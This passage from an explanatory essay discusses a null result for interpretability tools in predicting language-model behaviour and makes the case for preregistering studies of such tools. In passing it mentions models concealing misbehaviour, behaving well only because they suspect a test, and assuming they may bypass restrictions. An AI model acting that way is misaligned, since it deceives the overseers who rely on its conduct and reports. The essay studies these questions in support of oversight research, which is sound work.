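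Karvonen and colleagues also investigated why the descriptions helped so little. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the thing to be edited and the behaviour, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The prediction depended on whether one caused the other, which the descriptions stated explicitly for only 3 of the 479 true claims that the researchers examined. Vaguer clues in favour of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they were somewhat informative, but adding them to the transcript-based predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001.

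### Why the tools had helped with planted behaviours

The same kinds of tool had clearly helped in some auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training puts something into a model's activations that doesn't belong in the conversation, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had reported. In the Taboo task, for example, an investigator can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out one that isn't in the prompt, which is probably the secret word. This strategy fails on Gemma's mistake with randomNum because "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so they don't look out of place.

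The explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Unlike the investigator in an auditing game, the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge one proposed cause. The tools may have failed because the behaviours arose naturally, because the question was different, or both. Researchers could separate these possibilities by running the same test on models with planted behaviours, using claims about prompt edits for those models.

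### What the sample leaves out

The tools gave no uplift for Gemma even when Karvonen and colleagues restored all 4,433 claims, so the three final filters can't explain the lack of benefit.

Even this larger set excludes behaviours that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses, and those for which the investigator couldn't find a well-supported explanation by editing the prompt. A safety auditor may care most about something a model does once in a thousand conversations, or about a tendency that persists however the prompt is worded, and the tools might help more in those cases. The researchers would like to include rarer behaviours, which would require many more responses per prompt. Each evaluation run cost about $3,300 in fees for the investigator, plus the cost of running the target model, so other teams could afford to test tools on different prompts.

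The predictor was also limited to reading the model's activations and could not change them. Karvonen and colleagues had good reason for this rule, since a predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and altering the activations comes close to the same thing. But developers often use tools to intervene on a model, and the test can't show whether the tools are useful for that. The test also didn't include attribution graphs, which might supply the causal link that the descriptions lacked.

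*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) makes a similar case for interventions. The researchers traced how a change inside a model affected the text it then wrote, and found that much of the influence passed through the question and filler words rather than the meaningful words of the response. They acknowledge the null result but argue that such methods can complement a model's written reasoning. Their work concerns how an effect travels through a model, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reading activations didn't improve predictions.

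### How much room was there for improvement?

Nobody knows the best possible score on this test, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. If the transcript already allowed the best possible predictions, even a perfect tool would give no uplift.

There seems to have been at least a little room to improve on reading the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behaviour, and it then scored 0.015 higher on the unfiltered claims than Opus 4.8 did from the transcript alone. A much larger Qwen model scored 0.033 higher after similar training. But the models may not have drawn on their own internals to gain this advantage. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. Both may have learned from the examples how Qwen3-8B tends to behave.

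*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives more reason to think that useful information is available inside a model. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a separate role, called an observer. They tested it on questions such as whether Qwen had given in to the user's opinion or falsely claimed to have run code. The observer's average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models given the same training scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that access to Qwen's internals helped. But both did much worse than the outside model, which had no such training, so they may have failed for some other reason. The questions were also mostly about what Qwen had done, rather than what would happen after an edit.

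Developers of the natural-language autoencoder have considered the more pessimistic possibility. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the tool's descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Most of their other scores rose after they improved the tool in several ways, but this one didn't. They suggest, based on this null result, that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. If so, better tools of the same kind won't help with such questions.

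They also found that the benefit depends on which model reads the descriptions. For example, Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an author's native language from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the author's text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, the predictors were also far more capable than the models they studied. If the target model is as capable as any available predictor, an auditor might learn less from the transcript and more from a tool, but no one has yet tested this on sampled tasks.

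Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that a tool can outperform a transcript reader only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. The baseline, with an AUC of about 0.81, left many such claims. But he found that the autoencoder's descriptions may be too imprecise to separate close alternatives. He used the tool's reconstructor to compare a true description with a version containing one false claim, and the true one matched the activation better in only 60% of 35 comparisons. That isn't clearly better than chance, and the claims concerned only the conversation's content, which should be the easiest kind to get right.

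### Questions that no prompt edit can answer

The test has no direct practical use, because anyone who can run the model can also make the edit and count the results. Developers mostly want tools for questions they can't settle this way. In a post on Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues explain that the company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, often use these tools to examine what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing misbehaviour. They add that such behaviours tend to be more sophisticated than most in their sample, and that the model may represent them more clearly.

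Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, expands on this point in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the paper. He expects tools to be most useful where experiments on the prompt are hard to design. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test, and researchers would struggle to write a realistic scenario where it could do such harm. Marks still considers the new test fair, and it lowered his opinion of the tools. One model nearly always picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of shows, mainly because it was listed first. Marks thought a tool might have revealed this by showing that the model paid unusual attention to the first item.

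This limit could well hide a real benefit, but no comparable test has shown one. Claims about belief also often imply a prediction. If a tool suggests that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction, readers will find this reassuring only if they assume the model would have obeyed had it thought bypassing was forbidden. The null result gives them less reason to assume this. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence".

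The tools may also be better at scanning than at explaining. An auditor with a million transcripts can't read them all, and a tool that flags the few in which a model seems to suspect a test could save a lot of work, even if it can't explain how the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. The predictor never had to search, because the pipeline had already found both the behaviour and a possible cause. A fair test of scanning would start with a random sample of transcripts and compare what an auditor finds using the tool with what the auditor finds by having a language model read the same transcripts at the same cost.

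## Can preregistration work for studies of interpretability tools?

A team that samples its tasks at random can still draw a second sample if the first disappoints, or change the scoring after seeing the results. Preregistration makes such changes easier to spot. Before the study starts, the researchers file a plan with a website such as the Open Science Framework, which date-stamps it. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes a typical form, on which researchers state the hypothesis, the main measure, the analysis, the rule for excluding data and the number of observations. Researchers may depart from the plan if they report the change and their reasons.

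A registered report adds peer review of the plan before the study begins. A journal that accepts the plan promises to publish the results, good or bad, if the researchers follow the plan.

| Route to the bias | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pick tasks that suit the tool | Fixes the tasks, or a rule for drawing them, before the results | Reviewers can also reject a rule that favours the tool |
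| Developers operate the tool | Records who the operator is, but doesn't make that person neutral | Reviewers can ask for an outside operator |
| Failed attempts stay unpublished | Readers can compare the paper with the plan and see what is missing | The journal has already agreed to publish failures |

Registration does little about the first route unless the plan contains a sampling rule. In the earlier example of two equally good tools, a developer who guessed in advance which four of twelve tasks suited tool A could register those four and still expect a lead of about 5 points.

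Preregistration also reveals that a study went unpublished only if the plan is public. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that researchers who fear losing their idea to a rival can keep a plan private until they finish. But they can also keep it private for good if the results disappoint.

### The debate in language research and machine learning

In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, that mentioned preregistration. They suggested questions for researchers to answer in advance for several kinds of study. For error analyses, where researchers read through a system's mistakes, the questions cover how they will sample the outputs, which errors they expect and how many people will judge them. The aim is to get beyond papers that show a few failures next to hand-picked successes. The same questions would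 suit an interpretability case study.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Socart, the sceptic, says that many projects start from curiosity about a model and not from a hypothesis. Zeny answers that such work is exploratory and needn't be registered. Socart then objects that if registered papers look more trustworthy and get accepted more often, supervisors would steer students towards safe questions with predictable answers. That would be a loss for interpretability, where the evidence that Claude plans its rhymes came from researchers who had expected to find that it improvised.

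Socart's better argument is that language researchers mostly reuse existing data, so they can look at it first and register only the hypotheses that seem to work. A clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, before the first patient receives treatment. Requiring language researchers to register before anyone collects the data would allow only one registered study per data set. Zeny says this would be welcome because it would encourage researchers to collect new test data.

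For interpretability tools, Zeny is largely right. Chatbots give users new wrong answers every day, so a developer can register a study before the conversations take place. Preregistration is harder for studies of planted behaviours, because somebody has to train new models for each one.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts preregistration to machine learning by splitting the plan into two stages. Before training a model, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After training and before using the test data, they record the finished model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already seen the test data.

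One of their examples shows why the measure belongs in the first part. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and never mention the second.

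The two-part plan would suit interpretability tools because developers usually have to tune them. A second form, filed after tuning, would have prompted Sheshadri and colleagues to say whether their success rates in AuditBench included the 12 models they had tuned on.

Hofman and colleagues tried the preregistration forms on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes each to build a model that predicts depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to their choices before training. One student later decided a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the plan. When the researchers asked what the students would do if the model did worse than expected on the test data, three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data in ways that could make the final score misleading if they didn't report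 having done so, and two of them thought they should be able to keep updating the registration.

The trial had only six students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether registration leads to more accurate results. It does suggest that filling in a form makes people settle choices they would otherwise leave open, and that some of them will misunderstand its purpose without more training.

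### Six objections

Developers now often use AI agents as investigators, and trying another version of an experiment with an agent can take seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom this gives researchers. She tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards the first number seen. She combined nine models with different prompts, questions and other reasonable choices to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none and some showed the reverse, so a researcher could have reported whichever result they preferred.

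Vaccaro wants researchers to register the exact model versions, the full prompts and the rules for retrying or excluding responses. She answers six objections, with varying success.

One objection is that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep searching for a version that works. She is right that this increases the need for a safeguard, but it doesn't show that registration is a strong one, because a time stamp can't stop anyone from running extra experiments in private. Registration mostly helps people who intend to follow a plan but might otherwise drift from it.

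Others say that open code is enough because anyone can re-run the experiment. She replies, convincingly, that the code reproduces the published version but not the ones the researchers abandoned.

The hardest objection is that people can cheat by exploring widely and then registering whatever worked. Vaccaro would have them disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but thinks a public record makes lying riskier. But outsiders can hardly check such a disclosure. Tool developers can guard against cheating better by registering before the tasks exist, because they can't try out their tools in advance on, for example, next month's wrong answers.

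Some researchers object that preregistration is designed for testing hypotheses, while much AI research estimates or predicts something. Vaccaro answers that researchers can just as well preregister what they will estimate and how they will measure it. This is plainly true of tool studies, where the most useful results are a success rate and an uplift.

She argues that preregistration wouldn't hurt discovery because researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory. Her argument addresses what the rules allow, but not Socart's point about what journals and supervisors reward. Exploratory and preregistered work can follow each other, however. For example, after finding a planned rhyme in one couplet, researchers could preregister a count of planned rhymes in a random sample of couplets.

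The last objection is that any single registered plan is arbitrary, because thousands of others would be just as reasonable. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole range of versions and reporting them all. This is a good answer when AI agents do the work, but the number of runs grows quickly. Testing three prompts and three models on 20 tasks, with and without a tool, already requires 360 runs.

Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Vaccaro notes that registered studies in psychology tend to have smaller effects and more null results. But Hofman and colleagues point out that careful researchers may be more likely to register, so the difference may not come from registration itself. The same doubt applies to the one registered study in the SMOTE review.

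### Four registered studies of one problem

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) shows what registration involves in practice. A harness is everything around a fixed language model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the limit on output length and the program that reads the answers. Like developers of interpretability tools, harness developers try many versions and keep the one that scores best.

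An automated search found a harness that seemed to improve the results of a small model tuned on data about ageing. When the model had used nearly all of its output limit, the harness prompted it again with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The improvement held up on fresh data. Audits then showed that switching reasoning off from the start worked about as well for less than half the cost. They also found that the software had been sending the model the correct answers. Repeating the experiment couldn't reveal this fault because it was present in every repetition.

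Xu and Chen then ran four preregistered studies. They saved the first three plans to their own code repository and registered the fourth with the Open Science Framework in November 2026. An outside time stamp is stronger evidence that a plan came before the results, because researchers control their own repository.

In the third study, they tested a suspicion from the second study, that a searched harness may gain points mainly by giving the most common answer almost every time. The plan allowed a formal test of this on one benchmark, where the task is to label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The suspicion was wrong there, because all four harnesses scored 14 to 20 points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

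The pattern did seem to appear on Autocast, a set of forecasting questions, where the harnesses answered "no" at least 93% of the time. But the plan required at least 1,000 test questions and Autocast had 977, so Xu and Chen reported Autocast as exploratory, with no verdict. Without a registered minimum, they could easily have chosen 900 and presented Autocast as confirmation.

The plans didn't settle every decision in advance. In the first study, a rule for judging one kind of claim was incomplete. Xu and Chen chose between two readings of it after seeing the outputs, and their choice changed one verdict from inconclusive to failed. They report the totals under both readings. Before the fourth study, they ran a pilot under a rule that its results wouldn't change the hypotheses. They then added a comparison because of those results, which they also disclosed.

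The most instructive lapse came in the fourth study, which tested whether a harness neglects the rarer answer when the other answer dominates the search data. The researchers had promised in their plan to commit, before a certain stage, digital fingerprints of every request they would send to the models. Instead, their software saved the fingerprints just before each batch of requests, and nobody committed them in time. Xu and Chen mentioned this in a note before that stage but didn't call it a deviation.

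After the researchers had read the results, Codex, an AI coding agent, pointed out in a review that their own rule counted every departure from the plan as a deviation, and that any deviation made every claim in the study merely descriptive. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but 5 of the 12 claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria.

The penalty seems out of proportion, since late fingerprints are unlikely to have affected any result. Still, a strict rule prevents researchers from excusing their own lapses. Xu and Chen admit that they adopted the stricter reading after seeing the results, but that choice is less suspicious because it counted against them. A better plan would separate changes that could affect a result from lapses in record-keeping, and state a penalty for each.

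### Registration in interpretability research

Several interpretability researchers already register parts of their work. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in language models' mathematics. For each model, the researchers committed to six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any results on held-out data, and they report every outcome, including the failed predictions. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), the researchers registered a set of interventions on a network and their main predictions, and they label later analyses as post hoc. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes a table that labels the status of each analysis, distinguishing registered tests from pilots and from analyses whose decision rule was written only shortly before they were run.

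These three studies register claims about what happens inside a network. They don't measure whether an investigator solves more tasks with a tool than without it. They are only examples, though, and experiments in which people use explanations to make decisions may also include registered tests.

### A sample registration with 20 tasks

The railway's chatbot from the start can serve as an example. Its developers could file this plan on 31 October.

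| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | An AI agent explains more of the chatbot's wrong answers with the tool than without it. |
| Eligible tasks | All answers from November that customer service staff mark as wrong, if the chatbot repeats the error in at least 18 of 30 new responses. The staff know nothing about the tool. |
| Sampling rule | In December, a script draws 20 of these at random, using the month's first national lottery numbers as its seed. The team will not replace any task. If the tool can't run on one, that counts as a failure. |
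| Operator | One AI agent, with its version and instructions attached to this plan. It starts afresh for each run. A colleague who did not build the tool launches the runs. |
| Baseline | The same agent without the tool. With or without it, the agent can question the chatbot and may use 50,000 tokens per task. |
| Success criterion | The agent names a cause and proposes one edit to the conversation that should remove the error without giving away the answer. It succeeds if the edit lowers the error rate by at least 50 percentage points over 30 new responses. Two graders mark the responses without knowing which runs used the tool. |
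| Analysis | The team compares the two success rates and claims an uplift only if an exact sign test gives a p-value below 5%. |
| Stopping rule | The study ends after 40 runs, one with the tool and one without for each task. Nobody sees any grades before then. A run that crashes gets one restart, and a second crash counts as a failure. |
| Pilot tests | The developers tried 14 versions of the instructions on 30 wrong answers from October. |
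| Reporting | The team will publish a list of every attempt, including crashes, by 31 March, whatever the result. |
| Deviations | A change to the tasks, operator, grading or analysis makes the claim exploratory. The team will list all other changes. |

The lottery numbers prevent the team from trying several random draws and keeping the best one.

Suppose the agent explains 9 of the 20 wrong answers with the tool and 6 without it. It explains 4 both ways, 5 only with the tool and 2 only without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the success rate with the tool is about 23% to 68%.

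The sign test uses only the seven tasks where the tool made a difference. If the tool neither helped nor hurt on average, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time, so the team can't claim an uplift. Without the plan, the developers could have published the five successes as case studies, each with a baseline that failed.

A study with 20 tasks can detect only a large uplift. A split of six to zero would pass the test, but seven to one would not. With 100 tasks and the same proportions as before, the split would be 25 to 10, which chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time.

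Even if the team followed this plan perfectly, the results would show only how the tool performs when its developers write the agent's instructions. To test how it performs for a newcomer, the team could add a third set of runs with instructions written by someone who knew the tool only from its documentation, bringing the total to 60 runs.
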